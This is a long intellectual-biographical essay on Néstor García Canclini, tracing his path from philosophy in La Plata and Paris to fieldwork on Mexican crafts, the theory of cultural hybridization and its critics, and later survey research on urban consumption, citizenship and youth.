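# Néstor García Canclini: a career from philosophy in La Plata to cultural anthropology in Mexico

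## Philosophy in La Plata and Paris, and the road to exile in 1976

Néstor García Canclini, born in La Plata, Argentina, in 1939, is one of Latin America's best-known writers on culture. He has lived in Mexico since 1976. Anthropologists, sociologists and communication scholars read his work on crafts, art, television and digital media, and above all on hybridization (*hibridación*), his term for processes in which previously separate practices combine into new ones. He first trained in philosophy, and he told Fernández, Bugnone and Capasso that he never stopped practising it after he turned to anthropology and communication (*Entrevista a Néstor García Canclini*, 2023).

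### Phenomenology and structuralism

Much of García Canclini's early work concerns a disagreement between two schools of thought. One of these, phenomenology, is the philosophical study of experience as an embodied subject lives it. Its founder, the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, held that consciousness is always consciousness of something, such as the whiteness of a sheet of paper. To examine that relation, he proposed describing how things appear and setting aside the question of whether they exist. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty adopted this method but thought that nobody could carry it through completely, because the person doing the describing already lives in the world. He also held that science depends on this lived experience. A geographer, for example, can define a river only because people have first stood in a landscape and learned what a river is.

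Structuralists hold that language, kinship and culture follow systems of relations that individuals do not choose. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure analysed language as a system whose combinations speakers use without knowing them, and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss analysed kinship and myth in the same way. According to de la Garza Toledo's *Subjetividad, cultura y estructura*, in the broad form of structuralism that dominated twentieth-century social science, a person's position in the structures determined how they thought and acted.

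García Canclini wrote his thesis on whether one has to choose between structuralism and phenomenology, which are hard to reconcile. Structuralists treat what people report about their own experience as largely an effect of something else, while phenomenologists hold that any account omitting experience leaves out what it set out to explain.

### An education partly outside the curriculum

García Canclini began by studying both law and philosophy. People told him he would starve as a philosopher, his father had spent his working life as a court employee, and he himself worked in a juvenile court, where he took statements from children and adolescents every day. The job interested him, but the legal codes bored him, and he got sixes in law and nines and tens in philosophy. He gave up law after a few courses and turned to philosophy in 1958, according to the intellectual historian Emiliano Sánchez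 Narvarte (2021), in *Tras las huellas del símbolo*. He graduated from the National University of La Plata in 1964.

The department taught him phenomenology well but hardly any structuralism. Emilio Estiú, a translator of Heidegger, lectured on contemporary philosophy and had his aesthetics students read Proust and Pirandello. Narciso Pousa gave a year-long seminar on Hegel. Marx was mostly missing from the courses. Luis Farré taught the early manuscripts, but when students asked Estiú why his course left Marx out, he answered that Marx was "in the air". So a group of them asked Miguel Murmis, a former professor of the faculty, to teach them *Capital* in classes they organised themselves. García Canclini also met friends, including the future novelist Ricardo Piglia, once a week in a bar called La Modelo to read and argue about Marx.

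Part of his education came from the churches. His Baptist parents took him to services until he was sixteen. He stopped attending when he entered the university but stayed active in the Christian Student Movement, a left-leaning ecumenical network whose Brazilian members worked on Paulo Freire's literacy campaigns. In 1963 he published an article in one of its journals, *Cristianismo y sociedad*, on what Christian intellectuals ought to do. Drawing on Gramsci and Sartre, he argued that they should think alongside their communities and rid church practice of language that foreign missions had imported. The same network circulated the writings of Paul Ricoeur, a French Protestant philosopher who worked on the interpretation of symbols. Sánchez Narvarte argues that this is how García Canclini discovered Ricoeur early on. That seems right, because he was using Ricoeur's ideas before he went to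 study with him.

### Cortázar as "poetic anthropology"

In November 1965, in a paper on communication for a philosophy conference in La Plata, he had already followed Ricoeur in considering personal relations and institutions together. His 1968 book, *Cortázar: una antropología poética*, applied Ricoeur's ideas to Julio Cortázar, the Argentine novelist who wrote *Rayuela* (*Hopscotch*). It grew out of an essay on Cortázar that had won a special mention in a newspaper's competition the year before. "Anthropology" in the title means philosophical anthropology, the branch of philosophy that asks what a human being is, not the study of cultures through fieldwork. García Canclini was looking for Cortázar's answer to that question. He used "poetic" to mean a way of experiencing reality and remaking language, rather than verse.

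The method came from Ricoeur's book on Freud. For Ricoeur, a symbol has several meanings at once, and interpreters have to work out which are active in a given practice. García Canclini read Cortázar's stories as symbols of this kind. Cortázar wrote mock instructions for crying, singing and being afraid, making the rules of ordinary conduct look absurd by spelling them out. Just as the reader felt safe, something fantastic intruded. García Canclini took these intrusions as signs of possibilities that a society intent on predicting and controlling behaviour had excluded from its habits of thought. Ricoeur had called Marx, Nietzsche and Freud "masters of suspicion" because they doubted that consciousness understands itself. García Canclini added Cortázar to the list, but said that Cortázar's suspicion left room for hope and solidarity.

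Some later scholars see the future anthropologist already at work in this book, and García Canclini himself has called its title premonitory. Sánchez Narvarte (2023), in *Conspiradores, nihilistas y afligidos ante lo real*, objects that such readings project the later career backwards and separate the book from the debates of its decade. The objection is a good one, because in 1968 García Canclini was asking "what is man?" of literary texts, a question he now says he would not put so abstractly. When he returned to Kant's questions in a recent book on algorithms, he began by making them plural.

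### Paris and the thesis on Merleau-Ponty

García Canclini studied at the University of Paris X-Nanterre in 1969 and 1970 on a doctoral grant from CONICET, Argentina's national research council, with Ricoeur as his supervisor. He was drawn to Ricoeur because Ricoeur had no system to defend and worked on conflicts between disciplines, such as phenomenology and psychoanalysis. García Canclini took two of his seminars, on J. L. Austin and John Searle, philosophers who study what people do by speaking. He had not read either before, and found their approach too narrow.

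García Canclini chose Merleau-Ponty because many others had already written about Sartre and because he felt closer to Merleau-Ponty. In his first two books, Merleau-Ponty had also engaged with the experimental psychology of his time, which suggested to the young García Canclini that philosophy could be tested against other kinds of knowledge. He earned a doctorate from La Plata in April 1975, with the philosopher Rodolfo Agoglia as director, and another from Nanterre in June 1978, after he had left Argentina.

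Between the stay in Paris and the first of these degrees, García Canclini (1973) published an article on the problem of subject and structure, *Crítica de la razón Cientificista, Epistemología e Historia en Merleau-Ponty*. He begins by complaining that commentators had turned Merleau-Ponty into a sort of deputy to Sartre. In the most detailed commentary, Alphonse de Waelhens devoted 270 pages to *Phenomenology of Perception*, 40 to the earlier *The Structure of Behaviour* and 10 to history and politics. García Canclini wanted to recover the neglected parts because in them Merleau-Ponty reaches the subject through structures.

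He starts with *The Structure of Behaviour*. The classical theory of reflexes broke behaviour down into separate reactions, each with its own stimulus. Physiologists had since shown that an organism usually responds to the overall pattern of a stimulus, so nobody can predict the response by adding up the parts. Merleau-Ponty concluded that behaviour has a structure and that an organism and its surroundings modify each other. He reinterpreted Freud along similar lines, treating a childhood memory as a sign that the person never integrated some part of the past, rather than as the cause of an adult's dream or symptom.

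*Phenomenology of Perception* reverses the order and begins from lived experience, which it treats as the basis of all science. García Canclini valued the reminder that scientists depend on the circumstances in which they live and work, but objected that the book treats lived experience as though nothing had produced it. He took this objection from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who asked whether lived experience is the same for everyone and argued that what feels immediate results from a long history of earlier actions. But García Canclini rejected Piaget's alternative, which was to redescribe experience as self-regulation and equilibrium. He wrote that this imposes the categories of one field on another and leaves Merleau-Ponty's question unanswered.

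The position he ends up with is easiest to see in Merleau-Ponty's example of a child. The child is born into a world of existing roles, tools and institutions, but in time puts private experience into words and conduct, which become part of the culture that others inherit. Neither the individual nor the culture is simply the cause of the other. One therefore needs structural analysis to trace the influence in both directions, and philosophy to stop structural analysts from describing "the order of a world without men".

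García Canclini did not think Merleau-Ponty had managed this. In his eagerness to save the subject, Merleau-Ponty never fully admitted that the unconscious, or language, might work as a system independent of the person. He also saw people's relation to the world mainly as perception, whereas a Marxist would have emphasised labour and conflict. García Canclini wrote that Merleau-Ponty knew that knowledge has a history but had not applied this to how he practised philosophy.

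Merleau-Ponty hoped that anthropologists would build a general frame of reference with room for both the "native" and the "civilised" point of view. García Canclini's sharpest criticism was that the anthropologist who built it would be a Westerner. He also noted that in 1958 Merleau-Ponty favoured France's staying in Algeria. But he kept one lesson from the encounter with anthropology, which was that philosophers cannot understand other societies through imagination alone and need information about them before generalising. The article is a reading of books and contains no such information, but its conclusion gave anyone who accepted it a reason to gather some.

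### From texts to artists and their public

His literary criticism was moving in the same direction. In a 1970 article on Ricoeur, he argued that a word's many meanings make sense only in light of the history of its use. Applied to literature, this principle shifts attention from the text to the people who use it. In 1972 he praised the Argentine writer Macedonio Fernández for recognizing that readers change the meaning of a work, but criticized him for a nihilism that cut the writer off from other people. His essay on the Mexican poet Octavio Paz, also from 1972, was more critical. García Canclini objected that Paz's poet invents a world in an eternal present, which excludes history and therefore the possibility of changing together with others. He considered poetry that only celebrates the instant a mystical escape.

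He could learn from this kind of reading which certainties the writers of a period were attacking and what a society had excluded from its ordinary ways of thinking. But it could not show who read the books or what they did with them, and it revealed little about the galleries, publishers and markets that stood between artists and the public, all of which increasingly interested him.

His circumstances also contributed to the shift. *Entre artistas, teóricos y militantes* (Sánchez Narvarte, 2022) traces it to the people around him after he returned from Paris and began teaching philosophy and aesthetics to students who made art at La Plata's School of Fine Arts. In 1971, he and the artist Juan Carlos Romero advised a group of these students who painted a mural in the working-class district of Berisso. The mural was a block from the gate of the Swift meatpacking plant, where the workers passed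 it constantly.

In a 1972 article on artists in the city, García Canclini asked what it means to exhibit in a street or a square. The French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Alain Darbel had studied museum visitors and concluded that people without the right schooling lack the means to enjoy the works. García Canclini agreed with them that moving museum art outdoors would leave it elitist. But he thought the cause was art's growing separation from social life, not something the public lacked. He argued that artists should make art jointly with the people they wanted to reach.

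In 1976 he published the results of a larger study of Argentine artistic movements from 1960 to 1975. It examined the avant-gardes in relation to developmentalism (*desarrollismo*), the economic programme that was supposed to make the national economy independent, redistribute income and raise popular consumption. García Canclini argued that the programme's failure deprived cultural institutions of the money on which artistic renewal depended. Artists broke with the institutions and looked for a public in popular culture and political movements, until repression made that impossible too. He therefore attributed the slowdown in visual arts experimentation at the end of the 1960s to the breakdown of a way of organising relations between artists, intermediaries and the public, rather than to aesthetic exhaustion.

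Interpreting a novel could not have produced that explanation, and historians of Argentine art still use the work as a starting point. I think it is weakest on the public.

During these years he wrote a good deal about the sensibility and demands of "the people", but he cited only other researchers' studies of museum visitors.

### Dismissal and exile

By then he had lost his university posts. Paramilitary groups had been attacking the left since 1973. In 1974 the government appointed Oscar Ivanissevich as education minister, and under him right-wing Peronists took over the universities. Hundreds of professors lost their chairs. La Plata dismissed García Canclini along with his whole aesthetics team, and the government barred other universities from hiring him.

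Accounts differ on the year of his expulsion. García Canclini recalls it as 1974, while Fernández and colleagues give 1975 in their introduction to the same interview. Sánchez Narvarte, who worked with his university personnel file, places the wave of dismissals between the end of 1974 and the beginning of 1975, so either year is plausible. This timing also suggests that La Plata awarded him his doctorate only months after dismissing him.

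He got by teaching private courses in La Plata and Buenos Aires. One group of students were physics teachers who had lost their own jobs for ideological reasons and decided to study philosophy to stay intellectually active. He also lectured at the Centro de Arte y Comunicación, a private art centre in Buenos Aires that he later called a refuge. At the end of 1975 the publisher Nueva Visión told him it would not publish his book on Latin American art, which was already at the printer's; some of the artists he discussed were in prison or in exile. That same year paramilitaries came to the house of Agoglia, his thesis director, did not find him, and killed his son Leonardo, who was 24.

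In 1976 García Canclini left for Mexico with his family. He already had a doctorate from La Plata but had not yet defended his doctorate at Nanterre, as Sánchez Narvarte notes in *Entre la historia, la teoría y la sociología del arte*. By the end of the year he was teaching at the National School of Anthropology and History (ENAH). The book that Nueva Visión had dropped was published in Mexico in 1977 as *Arte popular y sociedad en América Latina*.

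## Fieldwork in Mexico and the theory of hybrid cultures

García Canclini taught social science methodology at ENAH, a subject a philosopher could teach without having done fieldwork. He knew anthropology mostly from debates between structuralists and Marxists. Within a few months he was taking undergraduates to Michoacán, a state in western Mexico, to study what happened to crafts when their makers had to deal with cities, tourists and competitive markets.

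### From the classroom to Michoacán

It helped that ENAH was renewing its teaching staff and paid for field trips. In *La antropología y México*, García Canclini (2017) remembers travel allowances, a van and some funds for publishing the results. In Argentina he had tried more than once to set up research groups, but political conditions and the poverty of the universities had prevented it. He also says anthropology helped him make sense of his new surroundings, as he had come from a country with a short and homogenised history to one where nobody could ignore the variety of ethnic groups.

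In Mexico, García Canclini at first kept asking a question he had brought from La Plata, how artists and the public could make art together. In his 1977 book on popular art he held that such an art would exist only when the peoples of Latin America controlled its production, distribution and consumption. Sánchez Narvarte, in *Néstor García Canclini y la pregunta por lo popular*, traces how the subject changed. From 1977 to 1980 García Canclini directed a project on crafts and popular festivals, and he and his colleagues and students made more than ten trips to Michoacán. He meant to study the objects, not the Indigenous communities that made them, but he soon decided that he could not understand the objects without living in the villages for a while and then following the artisans to the places where they sold.

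García Canclini took a new definition of "popular" from the Italian anthropologist Alberto Cirese, a follower of Gramsci whose seminar he attended in Mexico. Cirese held that an object or custom is popular because of its position in relation to the dominant culture, not because of any inherent quality. This put García Canclini at odds with several Mexican colleagues. Guillermo Bonfil Batalla wanted to protect what was authentic in Indigenous culture, and Rodolfo Stavenhagen wrote of the creative genius of the popular classes. García Canclini began to ask who used a mask and for what purpose, rather than whether it was beautiful or authentic.

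### *Las culturas populares en el capitalismo*

The book that came out of the project won the essay prize of Casa de las Américas, the Cuban cultural institution, in 1981, and Casa published it the following year. In it García Canclini explained that crafts had survived in a capitalist economy because several groups had a use for them. Peasants earned extra income by making them, and tourists wanted something typically Mexican. The leaders who emerged from the Revolution of 1910 had needed symbols to unite a country divided by language and ethnicity, and crafts served that purpose well.

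Artisans entered this market at a disadvantage to other producers. According to Sánchez Narvarte, García Canclini saw their new designs and sales methods as both an effect of capitalist expansion and an attempt to overcome this disadvantage.

In one of his examples, a villager hand-embroiders a rebozo, or shawl, for the feast of the patron saint, and within days a tourist buys it to decorate a flat in a large North American or European city. García Canclini concluded that a craft object becomes a commodity on its way to the buyer, although its production and design are not capitalist. If the rebozo had gone to a regional fair instead, its maker would have had to sell it on unequal terms. In a boutique, a rich customer might have bought it as a mark of distinction. In a museum, curators would have presented it as the heritage of the whole Mexican people, and visitors would have learned little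 about the village or the sale. Since the cloth is the same in every case, nobody can work out the rebozo's meaning from the cloth alone.

Victoria Novelo, a pioneer in research on Mexican crafts and capitalism, placed the change earlier. She had found division of labour and even wage labour inside craft production, so she preferred the term "craft commodities" from the start. Her point is a useful check on the method, because a researcher who follows a finished shawl to market learns much about its buyers but may overlook who worked for whom in making it.

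García Canclini's view led him to a conclusion that many folklorists would have disliked. He did not consider crockery with Indigenous designs to be popular art when Jalisco artisans made it in American-owned workshops to suit tourists. But he did consider a Goya painting to be popular art once a group of peasant workers in Morelia had reworked its theme and style into a mural about their community's problems.

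When he returned to Michoacán in 2002 to write a new introduction, he added web pages to the list of places where people sold crafts. García Canclini described these "virtual shops", in Spanish and English, as mixing modern business language with references to old and poor ways of life. The people who wrote them said less about ethnic communities than about small businesses. They promoted lead-free pottery and exportable textiles, and advised artisans to "optimise sales" to pay off overdue loans. He thought the ideal of authenticity now survived better in museums than in daily life.

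Web pages, however, mainly show how agencies and sellers want buyers to see them. In the same account, García Canclini says most crafts still circulate inside Mexico, in open-air markets and poor households, where people buy furniture, baskets and pots that cost less than those in supermarkets. Only a minority of pieces win competitions or attract tourists. He also cites María Teresa Ejea's 1990s study of craft buyers in Mexico City, which found that crafts sold better in the bazaars of middle- and upper-class districts such as Coyoacán, while shoppers in several working-class markets preferred plastic, enamelware and aluminium.

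### Tijuana and the road to *Culturas híbridas*

In 1985 García Canclini and Patricia Safa began to study exchanges and conflicts on the border between Tijuana and San Diego. The photographer Lourdes Grobet took pictures for the research. In Michoacán he had worked only with anthropologists, but in Tijuana he found that he also needed sociologists, economists, geographers and communication scholars. He has said several times that without the Indigenous communities and the border he might never have arrived at his ideas about hybridization.

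García Canclini also drew evidence from exhibitions of Picasso and Diego Rivera that the television company Televisa organised in Mexico in 1983 and 1984. Televisa advertised them daily across its media, and together they drew a million visitors. He asked whether anyone could still call this elite art, and by 1987 whether the division into elite, mass and popular culture had come to an end.

In *Culturas híbridas*, García Canclini (1990) turned that doubt into a theory. (Many references give the copyright date, 1989.) He opens by asking what strategies exist for entering and leaving modernity in a region where traditions have not yet gone and modernity has not quite arrived. Politicians and advertisers were urging Latin Americans to modernise, but wages had fallen back to their level of twenty years earlier, and postmodern philosophers were calling progress an illusion.

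García Canclini's first hypothesis is that uncertainty about modernity comes partly from the mixing of the traditional and the modern. Social scientists had usually attributed it to different groups' unequal access to modernity. For example, a family keeps Indigenous crafts and catalogues of avant-garde art on the same television table. Painters combine pre-Columbian, colonial and commercial images and rework them on a computer. Peasants who move to the city adapt their skills to city life and their crafts to city buyers.

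García Canclini also criticized the division of culture into high, popular and mass. He compared it to a building with art and literary historians on one floor, folklorists and anthropologists on another, and communication scholars on a third. He wanted "nomadic" social scientists who would use the stairs, or preferably redraw the plans. High art and folklore were not disappearing, he argued, but they were no longer separate worlds. Umberto Eco's *The Name of the Rose* was the subject of scholarly symposia and had also sold five million copies in twenty-five languages by the end of 1986. There had never been so many folk musicians and artisans, he wrote.

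His second hypothesis is that researchers who cross these boundaries will see Latin American modernization as various groups' attempts at renewal in countries where several historical periods exist at once, rather than as a foreign force that replaces local tradition. His third is that studying cultural mixture could help explain why both elites and ordinary people combine modern democracy with archaic relations of power. For example, a country may have a liberal constitution while local strongmen still settle matters through informal alliances. García Canclini called such arrangements "oblique powers".

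García Canclini chose the word "hybridization" because the alternatives were too narrow. *Mestizaje* usually refers to racial mixture, and syncretism to religion or traditional symbols. His formal definition, which dates from *Interculturalidad e Hibridación Latino* (García Canclini, 1999), covers new structures, objects and practices. Hybridization is sometimes unplanned, as with many effects of migration or tourism. Often people do it on purpose, through what he calls reconversion, putting an old skill or asset to use under new conditions. For example, a painter becomes a designer, or an Indigenous movement restates its demands in the language of ecology and broadcasts them by radio.

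García Canclini writes of "entering and leaving modernity" because he thinks people take up modern practices for some purposes and set them aside for others. In his view, modernity is not a stage that a country reaches once and for all. An artisan might sell masks to tourists through a website and then spend months of savings on a procession to secure the harvest. García Canclini would not call that artisan half-modernised, since both decisions make sense in the same life.

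According to *La interculturalidad en los estudios culturales latinoamericanos* (2013), in 2002 the Latin American Studies Association named *Culturas híbridas* the best book on Latin America. The book was twelve years old by then, so the date may well be a mistake for 1992.

### The objections

In *Mestizaje e hibridez*, a short text first published in 1997, the Peruvian literary critic Antonio Cornejo Polar (2002) warned against borrowing terms from other sciences, because metaphors keep their old associations. Readers connect hybrids with sterility, and he noted that a Spanish-English dictionary immediately gives "mule". He added that people had raised this so often that García Canclini now kept an impressive list of fertile hybrids.

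Cornejo Polar's more serious complaint was that the idea of *mestizaje* gives a harmonious picture of societies that are torn and at war with themselves, which suits those who would rather not see the conflict. He was gentler with García Canclini, but found the tone of his theory too celebratory and thought too many of its examples came from certain layers of society. He also praised the theory for being rooted in history. If people can enter and leave modernity, he reasoned, they can enter and leave hybridity as well, though not always freely or in their own interest.

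The critic Mabel Moraña made the political charge more directly. According to MigraMedia (2024), she objected that hybridity displaces Latin America as a place of subalternity, or subordination to more powerful groups and countries. A wider complaint, reported in the same source, is that postcolonial theory is too intellectual and has lost touch with the real world. The anthropologist Pnina Werbner joked that cosmopolitanism turns people into "multicultural gourmets".

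### His reply

In *Culturas híbridas y estrategias comunicacionales* (1997), García Canclini himself wrote that he needed to revise the answers in *Culturas híbridas* in view of free-trade agreements such as NAFTA and Mercosur and new work on multiculturalism. He answered his critics in the text of November 1999, two years before a new edition of the book appeared.

García Canclini answered the objection that hybrids, like mules, are sterile by calling it a nineteenth-century belief. Since Mendel, he wrote, plant breeders had crossed coffee, flowers and cereals to make them hardier. He added that social scientists had borrowed the term "reproduction" from biology without being bound by its biological meaning, and that a borrowed term should be judged by whether it helps explain something previously unexplained. This is a sound answer to the complaint about the metaphor, but he admitted that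 his own work had not yet met that standard. He called the theory of knowledge one of the weakest parts of his book, and said that most studies of hybridization only described mixtures and were barely beginning to explain them.

García Canclini conceded more on the question of conflict. He acknowledged that his quarrel with folklorists who prized purity might have led him to favour prosperous and innovative cases. He thanked Cornejo Polar for the idea of entering and leaving hybridity and developed it, arguing that people can join or abandon the process, and that others can exclude them from it or force them into a subordinate place in it. He also took up Cornejo Polar's work on Andean migrants in Lima, who may speak as provincials and as *limeños*, in Quechua and in Spanish, without blending the two. Herrera Pardo (2016) later devoted an article, *De las "metáforas culturales" a la "metonimia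 discursiva" en la crítica latinoamericana*, to the contrast between this "migrant subject" and García Canclini's hybridity.

The reply has two flaws. García Canclini quotes Cornejo Polar as accusing him of harmonising "torn and belligerent" worlds, but Cornejo Polar had used those words about *mestizaje*. García Canclini also grants that some people have no say in how cultures mix, but then writes that "we" can choose between a state of war and a state of hybridization. People forced into a subordinate position do not have that choice. Still, the concession improved the theory, because anyone who uses the theory must now ask who gains from a mixture and what resists mixing.

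García Canclini also revised his view of Tijuana, which he had called a laboratory of postmodernity in *Culturas híbridas*. When the anthropologist Fiamma Montezemolo asked him years later whether he still thought so, he answered that he now saw a laboratory of Mexico's social and political disintegration. He attributed this to an ungovernability that those in power had cultivated by tolerating illegal work and the growth of the mafias, and even giving the mafias political protection. He recalled that the presidential candidate Luis Donaldo Colosio was assassinated in Tijuana in 1994, and that no adequate investigation had established which forces were behind the killing. In 2017 he wrote that all of Mexico now resembled Tijuana.

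García Canclini attributes the change mainly to events, and Mexico had certainly become more violent. But his earlier reading was also selective. By his own account, he and others in the 1980s were fascinated by the city's creativity and its links between centre and periphery. Cornejo Polar had found much the same bias in García Canclini's examples.

### "Where are your diplomas?"

Some Mexican anthropologists have never accepted García Canclini as one of them. Lourdes Arizpe, then president of the country's professional association of anthropologists, invited him to join, but the association rejected his application because he had no diploma in anthropology. In 2014, when anthropologists invited him to lecture at a symposium on ethnography in the National Museum of Anthropology, they asked him what he thought of critics who said he was not an anthropologist.

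He had already made fun of the question of whether he is an anthropologist in a book, where he invented an interview with an "errorist" organisation that asks whether he is practising anthropology legally. His serious answer was that his diplomas don't make him an anthropologist, but he would rather people discussed his fieldwork and what he made of it. He considers himself neither "one hundred per cent, nor ninety per cent" an anthropologist, because he has also drawn on communication studies, sociology and urban planning, and he sees no other way to study a place like Mexico City. He pointed out that Clifford Geertz, one of the most admired anthropologists of the century, had also begun in philosophy. He also suspects that people doubt him partly because he is a foreigner.

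García Canclini is right that a diploma determines little beyond who may join an association. By the standard he proposes, the Michoacán project has a strong claim to be anthropology. He and his team returned repeatedly over three years and changed their research question because of what they saw. *Culturas híbridas* is harder to defend as anthropology because it relies on exhibition figures, book sales and other people's essays as well as fieldwork, though he never presented it as an ethnography.

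### From a few villages to a continent

In the critical survey *Teorías culturales posmodernas de Latinoamérica (y su importancia para la etnología)*, Schmidt (2003) describes the theory of hybrid cultures as concerned with change within popular cultures, including new ways of making and using popular art. Fieldwork suits the study of such change because a researcher who follows a shawl from a feast to a flat can show how its use changes and who takes part in the change. A few well-observed cases are also enough to refute a sweeping claim, such as the belief that industry must end crafts.

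Fieldwork in a few places is not enough to establish how common something is. García Canclini could not learn from trips to Michoacán what share of Mexican artisans lived better by selling to tourists, how many had given up and left, or whether Peru or Brazil resembled Michoacán. Even within Mexico, when he accompanied students to Chiapas, Oaxaca and Veracruz, he met forms of the Indigenous question that differed from those he had studied. Cultural mixture is also unusually easy to find in a border city, so research there is a poor basis for estimating how much mixture there is elsewhere.

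In the sympathetic thesis *Néstor García Canclini y la interpretación de América Latina*, Peron Loureiro (2009) credits García Canclini with an interpretation of the region based on empirical research and conversation with scholars from many countries. His own fieldwork in these years was in Mexico. When he writes about the Peruvian or the Venezuelan state in the opening pages of *Culturas híbridas*, he quotes a Peruvian sociologist and a Venezuelan writer. He could describe how particular people in Mexico combined the traditional and the modern, but hybridization across Latin America as a whole was a well-informed hypothesis that researchers in other countries would have to test.

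## Surveys and team research at UAM-Iztapalapa

In 1989, while still at ENAH, García Canclini began to assemble a team to survey samples of people and measure how common particular habits were. A year later he took the work to the Iztapalapa campus of the Metropolitan Autonomous University (UAM), in eastern Mexico City. He was still a professor there in November 2026, according to Sánchez Sorondo (2026), in *Néstor García Canclini*, an interview for the newspaper *La Nación*.

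### The campus and its surroundings

Some of García Canclini's former ENAH students had moved to the Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana (UAM), and they encouraged him to enter a competition to design its graduate programme in social anthropology. He dates this to 1990. In its profile of him, the university dates his teaching at Iztapalapa from 1995, but it also lists research he did for the university from 1990, so his date is probably right.

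García Canclini had to cross a district of factories, workshops and houses that the residents had built themselves to reach his classes. A few of his undergraduates were middle class, but many came from working-class families with little experience of higher education. Squatters lived on part of the campus until 2003, in wood and cardboard houses with earth floors and improvised electrical connections. The Central de Abasto, the city's wholesale market, was a kilometre away. It covers 328 hectares, and some 350,000 people work in or use it every day. Street vendors, unlicensed taxis and stalls of pirated discs filled the streets around the market.

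García Canclini repeats a colleague's joke that anthropologists began studying the city because the crisis of the 1980s had cut the budgets for trips to remote jungles. He gives more weight to the neighbourhood, which made it impossible for professors to stay shut in their classrooms.

### 1,500 households and sixteen studies

García Canclini's work on crafts had led him to ask what buyers did with them, and then to study cultural consumption more broadly, or how people obtain, use and give meaning to cultural goods. Mexican researchers had published few studies of it, almost all quantitative. His team first read the international literature, then surveyed 1,500 households in Mexico City and did ethnographic research at the same time. A random sample of that size can estimate a citywide percentage to within about two and a half points.

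The Urban Culture Studies Programme grew out of this work, and García Canclini coordinated it for 15 years. In 1993 a large grant from the Rockefeller Foundation let the programme hold an international competition for visiting researchers. Anthropologists, architects and communication scholars came from Spain, Italy, Argentina, Peru and Venezuela to join the UAM team. After four years they published *Cultura y comunicación en la ciudad de México* (1998), a two-volume collection of 16 studies. Contributors wrote about the historic centre and the outskirts, relations between neighbours and institutions, shopping centres, the image of the city in the press and on radio and television, and the rituals of protest marches. Ejea's research on craft buyers was part of this project.

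For another study, *La ciudad de los viajeros*, he worked with Ana Rosas Mantecón and Alejandro Castellanos on how people experience travelling across the city. They showed photographs and films from different periods to groups of people who travel a lot, including food deliverers, taxi drivers, mothers taking children to school and traffic police. The images prompted stories about how journeys had changed, which a transport survey measuring trip times would not have produced. The researchers' choice of pictures did have some influence over what people remembered, though.

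The city government, the national film archive and the national arts council also wanted audience research. The programme's members carried out studies for them and presented the results to officials in seminars.

### Consumption is "good for thinking"

García Canclini drew the most general conclusions from this research in *Consumidores y ciudadanos* (1995). Its best-known chapter is *El consumo sirve para pensar* (García Canclini, 1995), or "consumption is good for thinking". The title echoes Lévi-Strauss's remark that animals are good to think with.

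The chapter opens with a view he opposes, the everyday association of consumption with useless spending and irrational compulsion. People justify this association by their belief that all-powerful media drive the masses to grab whatever is on offer. Some even excuse poverty by saying that the poor buy televisions, video recorders and cars before they own a house.

In reply, García Canclini broadens the definition of consumption to the set of sociocultural processes in which people appropriate and use products. A purchase is only one moment in these processes, so a researcher who studies the purchase of a television also has to find out what the household does with it. He then questions the idea that audiences are docile. Studies of viewers had found that the family, the neighbourhood and the work group mediate between broadcasters and viewers, and that people reinterpret programmes within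 these groups. He also criticises market researchers for sorting customers by superficial tastes and ignoring how those tastes had formed.

Third, he argues that consumption has its own rationality. In economic terms, consumption completes what production began, so that capital can expand and workers can return to work. It also involves conflict, because consumers compete over what a society produces and who may use it. The rest of his argument comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the economist Baron Isherwood, who held that people use goods to make sense of events and to make their values public. Through clothes, food and music, people show others which group, generation or gender they belong to.

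Compulsive shoppers also keep an economy going, so consumption's economic role is no evidence that consumers think. The argument from Douglas and Isherwood does counter the charge of mindlessness, because choosing goods that others will interpret correctly takes judgement. But it doesn't establish how much power consumers have, since someone can think hard about what to buy and still have no say in what is on sale.

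That matters for the book's larger thesis about citizenship. The Brazilian edition, *Consumidores e cidadãos* (García Canclini, 2005), opens by contrasting consumers of the twenty-first century with citizens of the eighteenth. It argues that what people could buy had always affected how they exercised citizenship, but they assumed that equal rights made up for differences in buying power. Everyone could vote and feel that a party or a union represented them. As politics decayed and people stopped believing in its institutions, other ways of taking part grew stronger.

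García Canclini later restated the point in terms of belonging, arguing that citizenship includes the ways people appropriate goods and messages from many countries, in markets that no single state organises. Modern thinkers had tied citizenship to a territory and to the rights a state grants to those born there. But young people who follow the same music, or viewers of the same global networks, also belong to communities of consumers that cross borders, and national and local loyalties count for less, though they survive.

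Citizens have equal votes but unequal incomes, so if access to goods becomes part of citizenship, people with little money lose some of both. García Canclini did not present the change as a simple gain. He wrote that argument and criticism were giving way to the enjoyment of spectacle, and that anecdotes were displacing reasoning about problems. He rejected the contempt for consumers among those who complained of a "society of the spectacle", but he shared much of their worry about public debate.

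In *La globalización imaginada* (1999) he extended the question beyond the city to how people imagine globalization, which reaches them very unequally. Sánchez Sorondo reads the two books as refining the question of what it means to be a citizen when consumption organises most of life. The interview followed a public conference at the Buenos Aires museum MALBA on how Latin Americans had thought about globalization in the 1990s. García Canclini said there that opponents of globalization had never formed a single organised movement. He counted among them the World Social Forum, the Zapatista rebels of southern Mexico and the European Union, which he described as a regional market trying to entrench itself.

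### Young people and precarious work

In 2005 García Canclini helped design Mexico's National Youth Survey, which covered 44,000 young people in every region, and then wrote about how to interpret the data. He told Fernández and colleagues that one of the first problems was deciding who was young. Mexican surveys usually counted people from 12 to 29. European researchers had moved the upper limit to 35, because many people now lived with their parents until that age. At the lower end, many poor children went straight into informal work and never had an adolescence. He concluded that researchers should ask when there are young people, in which conditions and for which classes, before asking what youth is.

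Interviewers also read out several sentences and asked respondents to pick the one that fitted them best. The most common choice was that it is better to live from day to day because the future is so uncertain. The sample was so large that this answer is hard to dismiss as the mood of one city or class. But respondents choosing from a prepared list could not explain what made them uncertain, or what living from day to day involved.

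Between 2010 and 2013, García Canclini and his colleagues followed young visual artists, writers, editors, musicians and media artists in Mexico City and Madrid. Most of these young people had been to university. Promoters of the "creative industries", such as the urban theorist Richard Florida and several United Nations agencies, held that creativity was an efficient economic resource. The team wanted to see whether it worked that way in the daily lives of people who depended on it.

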